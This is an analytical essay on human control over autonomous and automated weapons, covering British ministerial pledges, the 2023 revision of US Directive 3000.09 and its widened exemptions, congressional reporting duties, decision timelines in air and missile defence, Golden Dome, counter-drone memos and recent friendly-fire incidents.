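Britain promised human control over weapons, a promise the Pentagon had avoided. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". He also said that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without involving a human in the decision. Because this second statement was limited to offensive systems, it did not cover ships' missile defences.

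In June 2013 a Foreign Office minister, Alistair Burt, repeated Astor's promise in Parliament and called it "an absolute guarantee of human oversight" (Hansard, 2013). Paul Flynn, an opposition member, asked about an existing naval weapon that worked entirely automatically once someone had set its parameters. Burt answered that setting the parameters "is the human element" and that nobody needed to press a button for each missile the ship fired. The British promise therefore sounded much stricter than the American directive but allowed roughly what the directive exempted. Burt also refused to turn the policy into a formal moratorium, arguing that existing law was sufficient.

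Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, had already argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that setting an autonomous weapon's parameters is not enough to count as control, since no one imagines such a weapon for which a person sets no parameters at all. The group also quoted a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and considered this lawful if the system could properly apply the laws of war. Article 36 thought this contradicted the ministers' promise of human control. The two are not quite contradictory, since a government can think something lawful and still decide not to do it, and the ministry also expected great technical difficulty. But the promise did not help an officer reading the note decide where human control ended.

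The group's alternative was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which it published that April as it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Under this standard, the people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. A single attack can include several targets, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that each needed to be considered separately. A crew might be able to justify switching Patriot to automatic for one incoming salvo, but leaving it in automatic all night would be much harder to justify.

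The campaign group Article 36 (2015) insisted that human control must mean more than a person pressing a button when prompted by a computer, which is very close to the American point about reflexive approval. But Article 36 also wanted a treaty to set a minimum standard of control for every attack. The United States replied that technology would soon make any such standard obsolete, and that people understood "human control" in too many different ways for the term to be useful.

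The second complaint had some basis. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". Speakers could mean control over a weapon, over some of its functions or over each attack, which are very different demands. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) told the Geneva talks that virtually all states wanted to keep human control over the use of force, though some called it meaningful and others effective or appropriate. Agreement had become easier to reach partly because the phrase had lost "over individual attacks", its most demanding part.

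British ministers kept repeating their guarantee. The government set out its position again in 2022, in an annex on autonomous weapons published with its defence AI strategy. The annex called it unacceptable for a weapon to choose and attack its own targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, campaigners welcomed the recognition of a limit but complained about the lack of detail. "Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control", and "context-appropriate" allows the same flexibility that the Pentagon had defended in Geneva. The government made this change publicly, and it would not have required anyone aboard the ship that Burt had described to do anything differently.

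## The 2023 reissue of the directive and its use to 2025

Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. It kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the main standard and still required senior review before development and again before fielding. Developers could now find out much more easily whether a weapon needed that review. But the new version also exempted more weapons from the review and dropped a rule about drones that lose contact with their operators.

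### What changed in the text

Breaking Defense counted 24 pages in the new version and 15 in the old. Much of the added text explains procedure. The table compares the clauses that matter most for human oversight.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Unchanged |
| Testing and training | Must "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Must provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
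| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Supervised defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles | No senior review | No senior review, even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | No senior review |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on drones that lose contact | Must not select and engage new targets | Rule dropped |
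| Modified weapons | No specific rule on repeat reviews | New review if an approved weapon changes substantially |
| Exempt weapons | No record required | Written record of why the weapon is exempt |
| Waivers | Three reviewers request one together | Any one of four officials may request one |
| After fielding | Test changes to the weapon | Also monitor changes in its surroundings |

The department tightened several requirements. A weapon now has to keep each engagement within the intended area as well as the intended time. If it cannot, it has to stop or get further instructions. Scharre (2023) concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and place. Before development, the senior reviewers also have to check how the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target.

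The new text defines the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon, a term that had caused much confusion. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model counts as autonomous. Scharre considers this the directive's most significant clarification, though some cases remain hard. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent to attack a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

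Weapons that use AI now have to follow the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" matters most for oversight, because it means people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A related clause, which applies whether or not a weapon uses AI, calls for technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Patriot's operators had been unable to audit or explain many of that system's rules.

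A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises developers on whether a weapon needs senior review and helps the reviewers examine it. Its members come from the offices responsible for policy, procurement, research, testing, AI and law, and from the Joint Staff. Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* that the group would "put the paper package together" and that senior officials would still decide. The group is an improvement for developers who had not known whom to ask. But it advises developers only when a service or agency asks, and the directive gives it no power to call in a weapon for review if nobody has submitted it.

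The new record-keeping rule is meant to catch cases where nobody checks whether a weapon needs review. Procurement guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. If they do, the department will be able to distinguish those cases from valid exemptions.

### The rule on lost communications

The 2023 text omits the Department of Defense's 2012 rule for drones that lose contact with their operators. Scharre's comments on the clause that used to contain the rule discuss the new wording but not the deletion.

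Part of the protection survives in the semi-autonomous exemption, which now covers only weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to choose its own targets once jamming cut its link would have such a mode, so it would need senior review unless another exemption applied. The result would have been similar in 2012, when a weapon that did not meet the rule could still go to the senior reviewers for approval.

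The deletion makes more difference when the weapon does something its designers did not intend. If a software fault caused a drone to attack a new target after losing contact, the drone would fail a specific design requirement in the 2012 directive. Under the 2023 text, the designers have only general duties to test the weapon and minimize failures, although the directive lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure.

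Losing contact with a weapon also matters more under the new exemptions, because operators may be supervising it from far away. Breaking Defense interprets the directive as allowing a networked weapon to fire when the network is down and nobody is on site. The Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon suggests otherwise, because it requires a design that lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. A weapon that operators cannot reach hardly meets that requirement. However, the directive does not expressly require such a weapon to stop firing when the link fails, so a designer could reasonably want clarification before building one.

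### One battery on the flow chart

The directive now includes a flow chart, made up mainly of four yes-or-no questions, for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of the questions is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary procurement process. Otherwise it goes to the senior reviewers, who can reject it.

A hypothetical new missile battery sits on a hill 30 miles from the air base it protects. Its operator is at the base and can stop an engagement over the network. In automatic mode, the battery fires at incoming missiles and drones unless the operator intervenes.

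A weapon does not need senior review if an earlier senior review already covers it or if it is intended only for semi-autonomous use. Neither exemption applies to the battery, which is new and has an automatic mode. Supervised weapons that target equipment and defend a crewed base or platform against sudden or massed attack are also exempt. The battery meets these conditions, so it does not need senior review.

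In 2012 it would have needed one, at least on Scharre's reading that the old exemption covered only weapons in the same place as the people they protected. The new text still describes the exempt task as "local defense" but sets no maximum distance between the weapon and the base.

Suppose the same battery instead guards uncrewed patrol boats. It no longer qualifies under the question about crewed bases and platforms, because nobody is aboard. But another question on the chart covers supervised weapons that target equipment and defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels. The battery fits that description, so it is again exempt from senior review.

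The conditions are looser this time. Scharre noticed that a weapon defending uncrewed vehicles does not have to be meant for sudden or massed attacks. The battery could therefore be exempt even if its owners intended it to engage a single slow aircraft that the operator had ten minutes to identify, a case where the usual argument for automatic fire, that a person would be too slow, does not apply. Crewed aircraft also count as equipment, so the battery could kill a friendly pilot by mistake while defending uncrewed boats.

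Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work." Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be there to defend the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carried supplies and an autonomous cannon and could fight a tank formation it came near. The rule would forbid the cannon to target people, but tanks usually have people inside. The example is less alarming because an operator would still have to supervise the cannon, but the directive does not define how far defence extends.

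If the battery's owners instead wanted it to hunt aircraft over enemy territory in automatic mode, neither defensive exemption would cover it. The last exemption, for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force such as jamming, wouldn't apply either. The battery would need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. Even an exempt battery must meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing, training and legal review.

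### Changes after approval

A weapon can change a great deal after it passes senior review, especially if its developers keep updating the software. The 2023 text requires a new review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, points out that adding autonomous functions to a weapon already in use can also trigger a review. Human Rights Watch (2023) suggests that this could answer an old complaint that armed drones had avoided proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

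The directive compares a modified weapon with what the senior reviewers approved, rather than with its latest version. This could prevent the kind of gradual change that Vaughan found at NASA. Ten small updates might together be substantial even if none is on its own. But someone has to assess their combined effect, and the directive does not define "substantially".

The repeat review also does little for weapons like Patriot. Developers can upgrade an exempt weapon as often as they like without a senior review, as long as its intended use stays within an exemption. The human role in Patriot shrank through a long series of upgrades, and the same could happen again.

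The new monitoring duties also cover exempt weapons. The services, the research under secretary and the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) must arrange monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing. For example, a radar tested over open desert may need new tests before it operates beside a busy airport. DOT&E also sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service.

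For weapons that go through senior review, the reviewers must also confirm before fielding that someone will monitor changes in data and in how people use the weapon. The general monitoring duty does not mention use. This gap matters because the Army's use of Patriot's automatic mode changed after 1991 in ways that an engineer checking only the design and surroundings might have missed. The directive requires periodic reviews of training and procedures for all these weapons, as it did in 2012, but a review of written procedures may not reveal that crews have stopped following them.

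### Whether it was only a clarification

Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change" and said the 2012 approach remained sound. Kahn largely agrees, and credits the new version with clarifying which weapons needed extra scrutiny, after many people had for years mistaken the directive for a ban. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought clearer rules would also make development easier, because managers would know what approval required.

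Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was among the critics of the new directive. "It's not a policy of self-restraint," she said. Horowitz would not have disputed this, since he told reporters that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, but he and the critics disagreed about whether restraint should have been the goal.

Human Rights Watch also objected that "sufficient confidence", which appears six times in the new text, is weaker than "ensure". Scharre calls it a softer requirement too. The new phrase may be more accurate, since no amount of testing can guarantee that a weapon will work as expected, but someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could make the phrase more definite.

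The department also removed several references to "control". An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, a distinction American diplomats had been drawing in Geneva. Some of the deleted phrases referred to enemies taking control of a weapon, which the new text still covers as interference by "unauthorized parties". The deletions therefore seem to matter more for the international debate than for weapon design.

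Another objection is to the new definition of "unintended engagements", the accidents that the directive is supposed to reduce. The 2012 definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 definition refers to force used "against" them, and Human Rights Watch feared that this wording might leave out unintended harm to civilians from an attack on the right target. The official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition. The new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which weakens the objection.

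The wider exemptions are better evidence for the critics. Some weapons that had needed two senior reviews now needed none. The Department of Defense had a plausible military reason, since Breaking Defense links the change to the department's effort to spread out its defences and network them. But Horowitz's description fits the main standard better than it fits the exceptions. In its press release, the department listed requirements for weapons but did not mention the wider exemptions or the deleted rule on lost communications.

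Waivers also became easier to request. Scharre notes that a change from "and" to "or" in the list of reviewers means, at least in theory, that one official can now request a waiver without the others' agreement. An official who favoured a weapon could therefore try to avoid a review in which a colleague might have stopped it. The waiver clause also no longer exempts the legal review from being waived, although a separate clause still requires the services to conduct one.

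The 2023 reissue was a revision rather than drift, because an official with the authority to change the policy did so and the department published the full text. But readers who relied on its description as a clarification could easily have missed how much the exceptions had grown.

### Silence about reviews

In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed senior review. After the reissue, officials would not say whether that was still true. At the briefing for campaigners in January 2023, an official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons the directive covered but would not discuss specific weapons.

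That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that [3000.09] process," and indicated that the details were classified. This is the clearest public sign that the department had begun using the new procedure. But "process" could also mean the working group's early discussions, so the remark does not establish that any weapon had reached the three senior reviewers. A month later, a spokesperson again declined to discuss particular weapons. DefenseScoop asked whether silence was official policy and got no explanation.

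The department may have good reasons to keep a weapon's name or abilities secret, but it could still publish the number of reviews or explain in general terms why reviewers found a human role appropriate or inadequate. Without this information, developers outside a classified programme have little to learn from, and the public cannot tell whether the standard is becoming looser.

### Replicator and the pressure of a deadline

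In August 2023 Hicks launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to keep pace with China. She said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. But *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that people expected the program to force earlier decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, while outside experts expected faster machines to leave people with only a supervisory role.

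Replicator's developers could not avoid senior review just by calling a drone a prototype, because the 2023 text defines fielding to include prototypes in operational use. But the deadline gave them a reason to choose designs that did not need review. They could have an operator select each target, which would preserve a real human decision if the operator had enough time and information. They might also describe a weapon as defending an uncrewed vehicle, or ask for a waiver for urgent need.

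Just Security uses Anduril's Altius drone as an example of how much can depend on the chosen procedure. Anduril, a defence company, marketed the drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator had to make the final decision to engage. The drone was apparently capable of more autonomy than its users allowed. If they stopped requiring that decision, the drone could become an autonomous weapon with little change to its hardware, and the directive would require a review unless an exemption applied.

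Replicator's effect on the timing of reviews is unknown. When Bajak asked in November 2023 whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokeswoman would not say, so outsiders could not tell whether Replicator had sped up such assessments.

### What Congress required

Congress responded with three reporting duties. The first, in the defence act for fiscal year 2024 (*Congressional Notification of Changes to Department of Defense Policy*), requires the Secretary of Defense to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Secretary must describe the change and explain the reasons for it. This should make an unexplained deletion harder to repeat, but the committees may hear about a change only after it has taken effect.

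The act for fiscal year 2025 went further. Its provision *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* requires an annual report to Congress on the weapons that the department has approved, rejected, exempted by waiver or placed under review. The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and also had to cover earlier years. The requirement ends in 2029.

The act for fiscal year 2026 added a duty to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the notice to describe the weapon, explain the waiver and estimate how long it will last. This makes a waiver harder to keep quiet, but the committees still learn of it only after the Deputy Secretary has granted it.

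The annual report could finally show whether anyone had used the senior review. But it does not have to list weapons that were exempt from the start, such as the battery guarding uncrewed boats. The department is supposed to document those exemptions internally, but Congress did not ask for those records. The law also does not define "lethal autonomous weapon systems". The Congressional Research Service uses the term for weapons with the human out of the loop and treats supervised weapons separately, so the department might leave those out of the report.

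DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) noted that the report must be unclassified, which it considered important for public transparency. But the law allows a classified annex and requires the Secretary only to send the report to the committees, not to publish it. The first report does not appear to be public. In March 2026, nearly three months after that report was due, the Congressional Research Service described the reporting duty without citing a report. It also wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons.

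## Air and missile defence as warning times shrink and networks grow

Directive 3000.09 exempts most air and missile defences from senior review, including supervised weapons spread across a network. The human role in these systems therefore depends on how much time a crew has, what it can find out in that time, and what someone decided beforehand. Advance decisions matter more now that operators don't always approve each shot. Someone may instead choose beforehand which areas to defend, which objects to shoot at and when the system is allowed to fire by itself.

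### How much time a crew has

The time available for a decision is what remains after everything else that has to happen:

time to decide = warning time − tracking time − launch time − interceptor flight time

Warning time is the period between first detecting a target and the last moment when destroying it would still be useful. Bode and Watts collected reported response times for systems running automatically, covering both tracking and launch. These were about six seconds for many short-range systems, such as the Goalkeeper gun, and nine to ten seconds for Russia's long-range S-400 missile system.

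The table combines those response times with illustrative round numbers, because the real values vary and are often secret. The mortar round leaves the tube at 200 metres per second and an angle of 60 degrees. Ignoring air resistance, it lands 3.5 kilometres away after 35 seconds. Radar detects it five seconds after firing, and the gun has to hit it at least three seconds before it lands. The ballistic missile flies 300 kilometres in about four minutes. The battery's own radar can detect it only over the last 100 kilometres, which take 82 seconds, and the interceptor has to hit it at least ten seconds before it lands. The drone flies at 50 metres per second, is detected 10 kilometres away and has to be stopped at least one kilometre away.

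| | Mortar round | Short-range ballistic missile | One drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 27 s | 72 s | 180 s |
| Tracking and launch | 6 s | 10 s | 6 s |
| Interceptor flight | 2 s | 20 s | 10 s |
| Time to decide | 19 s | 42 s | 164 s |

In nineteen seconds, an operator can press a button and perhaps check that no helicopter is in the line of fire. But if a mortar team fires a round every four seconds, an operator who approves each interception separately soon has only four seconds per round. It makes more sense to approve the defence against the whole attack.

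The effect of numbers is even clearer with drones. An operator has almost three minutes for a single drone, but only about four seconds for each if forty arrive together. If hills hide them until they are three kilometres away, the operator has 24 seconds for all forty.

The weapon can run out of time too. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) notes that a laser engages one target at a time and has to stay on it for several seconds. At five seconds per drone, a single laser would need 200 seconds to engage forty, longer than the warning time in the example. Somebody has to decide which drones it should engage first and which to leave to other weapons, and there is little time to do that once the attack has begun.

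A network can restore some of the lost time. If a satellite reports the ballistic missile's launch one minute into its flight, and the battery can act on that report, the time to decide rises from 42 seconds to almost two and a half minutes.

The time a crew needs depends on what it has to find out. A crew can identify a mortar round by its path, so a very short decision may be enough. A drone is harder to identify because it may be friendly. A single drone seems to give a crew the most time, but the crew may also have the most to work out. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

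### What people approve

People make part of the decision before a target appears. In the typical engagement that Bode and Watts describe, the system compares an object's path with approved engagement zones, which people have drawn using the routes of airliners and friendly aircraft. If several targets appear, programmed settings determine their order. Whoever supplies the routes and chooses the settings therefore influences every later shot. A mistake at this stage can go unnoticed until the shooting starts, as when nobody loaded the identification codes into the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

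Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. The people who choose which areas to defend therefore decide in advance which rockets to let through. The operator has a much narrower role during an attack. Bode and Watts quote a 2012 Human Rights Watch description of human involvement in such systems as "limited to accepting or overriding the computer's plan of action" within seconds. This description leaves unclear whether Israeli crews must accept each plan before it goes ahead, which would put them in the loop, or can only override it, which would put them on the loop.

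The Army lets very junior commanders decide when to fire at rockets and mortar rounds, but one decision may cover many shots. The Phalanx gun, for example, can find and engage targets by itself in automatic mode. In 2014 Lord Astor, the British defence minister who had promised human control the year before, told Parliament that a human had to authorize weapons release even for Phalanx. Yet British doctrine describes an automatic mode that can destroy incoming rockets "within very limited parameters". Both accounts can be true if British crews never use that mode, or if switching it on counts as authorizing every shot it then fires. The second reading is close to Alistair Burt's 2013 argument that setting the parameters was the human element.

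Bode and Watts cite people involved in designing India's missile defence who described it as so automated that a person might be needed only to abort an interception.

The US Army is connecting its radars and launchers through the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which lets a crew use one unit's radar to guide another unit's missile. The crew works in an engagement operations centre instead of a control van tied to one battery. The same equipment supports both centralized and decentralized control, so IBCS does not by itself determine who approves a shot.

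A shared picture would have helped the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado. It could also spread mistakes, because a false track or wrong label might reach every crew at once. The crews may then take their agreement as confirmation, although none of them has checked independently.

These arrangements can be compared by how much a single approval covers, which could be one missile, one salvo or everything that arrives before the crew switches automatic mode off. Bode and Watts note a concern about how long a system stays in automatic mode and how many targets it can engage before a person intervenes. An order requiring only that "a human authorizes weapons release" limits neither the time nor the number of targets, so both can grow a great deal without anyone changing the order.

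### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned US shield against missile attack, includes interceptors in orbit. Each can reach a missile only while the missile's engines are burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it within range. A large attack could involve hundreds of launches, and several interceptors might be able to reach the same missile. Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that this leaves "no time for a human decision on each shot."

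General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, but that the military can automate more of it as threats come faster.

This is unusually candid, since officials often promise human control without admitting that it will shrink under attack. But Gopalaswamy and Dant object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. Somebody has to judge that the threat has accelerated and decide which engagements the system may then handle alone. The system also needs a rule for tracks that might be either a missile launch or debris. An enemy who learns what moves the slider could try to move it.

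If the department settles these questions beforehand and names the person who moves the slider, greater automation during an attack would be an authorized change. Otherwise, officers will have to improvise in the first minutes of a war, with far less time than the commanders who devised the launcher workaround in 2003. If the statute requiring an "affirmative human decision" for certain defences against strategic missiles covers Golden Dome, lawyers will also have to settle whether moving the slider counts as that decision for every shot that follows.

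Gopalaswamy and Dant take Israel's Home Front Command as their model. A radar detection there can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval, because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This is a good model for preparation but an imperfect one for firing interceptors, because a false alarm only sends people to a shelter, while a mistaken interception could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite.

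They also searched the programme's contract awards and found money for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rule connecting sensors to weapons or for a test of that rule. They work in the industry that would sell the missing piece, so they have an interest in the government ordering it. The military has done some work on the connection. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Brian Gibson as saying that the first large tests were meant to validate software and new "sensor-to-shooter linkages". Such a test can show that a radar track reaches the right interceptor, but it does not necessarily settle who may authorise the launch.

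The rule could matter well beyond the United States, because the command system could migrate to American forces overseas, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*. Patriot's automatic mode similarly began with logic borrowed from Safeguard. Settings that are reasonable for defending the American homeland against a nuclear attack would need a new review before anyone used them over a crowded air base.

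### The counter-drone memos

The Pentagon's push to act faster against drones is a response to a real failure. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley, an Air Force base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but, by Gopalaswamy and Dant's account, could not work out their purpose and had nobody with the authority to act. More automation would not have helped without someone who was allowed to decide.

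In a memo released on 2 October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials who review counter-drone requests to treat any delay as an operational risk, Vincent reported. The memo also sought to shorten security approvals for tested systems from months to days or weeks. JIATF 401, a joint task force for countering drones, would keep a shared collection of hazard assessments so that each safety review would not have to start from scratch.

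Hegseth then issued a new version dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) compares it with the first. Senior officials must record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The new version also drops a line about that deputy helping to coordinate reviews before fielding.

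As Vincent describes them, the memos mainly concern buying and fielding equipment and do not change who may order a shot. They could still affect human oversight indirectly. An official who refuses a request has to report a risk, but Vincent describes no similar requirement for an official who approves a system that later hits the wrong aircraft. Suppose a reviewer wants another month to test whether a new interceptor can tell a hostile drone from a small private plane. The task force's records will list the delay as a risk, but the mistake that testing might prevent will not be recorded anywhere unless it happens.

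Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Some of these restrictions are pointless, and sharing hazard assessments seems a sensible way to cut duplicated work, but others exist because someone fired at the wrong target. The legal reviews remain, but they now pass through an organization whose job is to remove delays.

### Whether practice lowered the standard

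Bode and Watts think systems like these have changed what people regard as adequate human control. They catalogued 28 air defence systems from the 1970s onwards, which at least 60 countries have operated. Eleven were short-range, eleven defended wider areas and six were built mainly against ballistic missiles. They then studied four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft: Aegis (Iran Air Flight 655), Patriot (the friendly-fire incidents), Buk (Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, over Ukraine in 2014) and Tor (Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, over Iran in 2020).

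Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. It can lack significance, because an operator has too little time or understanding to deliberate. It can also come to mean less over the years, as successive upgrades give the machine more tasks. For example, new algorithms reportedly helped Goalkeeper detect targets and switch between them faster. Bode and Watts argue that people eventually treat the operator's reduced role as appropriate, although no government has openly defended it as a standard.

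In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to go wrong, and what is happening around them, and can question the machine's choice. A six-second response time makes all of this doubtful in automatic mode.

They chose the four case studies because something had gone terribly wrong, so those cases cannot show how often crews exercise good control or how many mistakes automation has prevented. People decided to fire at the Iranian airliner and the Tornado, so those cases are weaker evidence that the human role had shrunk, though they do show that a human decision can be badly informed, which matters for the first sense of "meaningless".

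The catalogue is less exposed to this criticism because Bode and Watts deliberately included Iron Dome and Phalanx, which others had called unproblematic. But response times and target counts describe what a machine can do, not how crews use it. Bode and Watts acknowledge this and describe the entries as indicative. Rules of engagement are often secret, manufacturers may exaggerate, and a system may have an automatic mode that its owners seldom use.

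Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants to ban autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and give a person the chance to override them. Supporters of these systems can add that they save lives, and that a crew has little time to deliberate once a mortar round is in the air.

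Bode and Watts could take the campaign's statement as proof that the lower standard has spread even to its natural opponents. But it could equally mean that the campaigners examined these systems and found them acceptable. Distinguishing between these explanations requires cases in which armed forces reduced the human role even though they had plenty of time to decide. Automatic fire against a mortar round doesn't meet that test, because the round's short flight time explains it without any change in standards.

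Patriot is such a case, because the Army kept using automatic mode after the 1991 war even though no one had ever answered the original objection to using it against aircraft. The 2023 exemption for supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles is another, since it applies even when an attack is neither sudden nor massed. These two examples support Bode and Watts better than the airliner disasters do.

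Bode and Watts also argue that the need for speed reinforces itself. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, said that with today's reaction times there was "no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". Bode and Watts call such reasoning something like a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their warning is persuasive for drones or aircraft, where a better radar or a wider safety zone could provide more time instead, but Hill seems to be right about salvos of ballistic missiles.

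### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Later reports suggest that a fighter pilot shot down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, although early commentators treated the loss as another warning about automated air defence.

CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, blamed Kuwaiti air defences but did not identify the weapon, and "air defences" can include fighters as well as missile batteries. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, which happened during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

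The Wall Street Journal soon reported that the weapon was a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays the Journal's account, in which a US official said one pilot had fired three missiles. Another source said Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before, and that one had killed six American service members at a port. Kuwaiti officials were on edge when their radar detected approaching aircraft.

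Unverified video from the ground supports the fighter explanation. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judged that it showed an F/A-18 attacking at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not. The former pilot could think of only one procedural explanation, and considered it barely plausible, which was that a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the target and the Kuwaiti pilot then saw what he expected to see.

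Other accounts conflict with this one. New Lines Magazine, which had favoured the Patriot explanation on 5 March, used the case to warn about AI. Laird's opinion article, *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blamed air defence operators working from a cluttered radar picture. In June, Iranian state television showed three men who said they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait at low altitude and caused the confusion. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported their claim and noted that the Wall Street Journal's account was still uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's October list, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), attributes the loss of the three F-15Es to friendly fire without naming a weapon or a cause.

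The fighter explanation is the most likely on this evidence. If it is correct, automatic mode is largely irrelevant, because the pilot had to select a missile and pull the trigger each time. Investigators would mainly need to find out what the pilot saw, whether the F-15Es answered an identification signal, and what a controller had said about them. If a controller passed on a wrong label from a radar screen, the shootdown would resemble the loss of the Black Hawks in 1994, when a person at every stage relied on someone else's identification. If a Patriot fired instead, investigators would also need to establish its mode, who held engagement authority and what the crew had approved.

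Two other recent losses are also weak evidence against automation alone. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the inquiry blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the jet went down after a series of Iranian drone and missile attacks, and that the investigation is still open.

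## Human approval of AI-suggested targets in Gaza and Iran

Unlike a missile battery in automatic mode, which fires unless its crew stops it, the software that Israel and the United States have used to choose targets for air strikes only makes suggestions, and a person has to approve each one before an attack. The commitment to keep a human in the loop is formally met whether that person studies the target for a day or for a second, so it can remain in place even if approving a target comes to involve almost no checking.

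### Why Directive 3000.09 may not apply

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems. A program that reads satellite images and proposes a list of buildings to target does not fire a weapon, and the missile that later hits one of those buildings may be an ordinary one. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the military's use of AI. That is a fair description for software that only recommends targets, but it is too broad as a general claim because the 2023 text has rules for weapons that contain AI.

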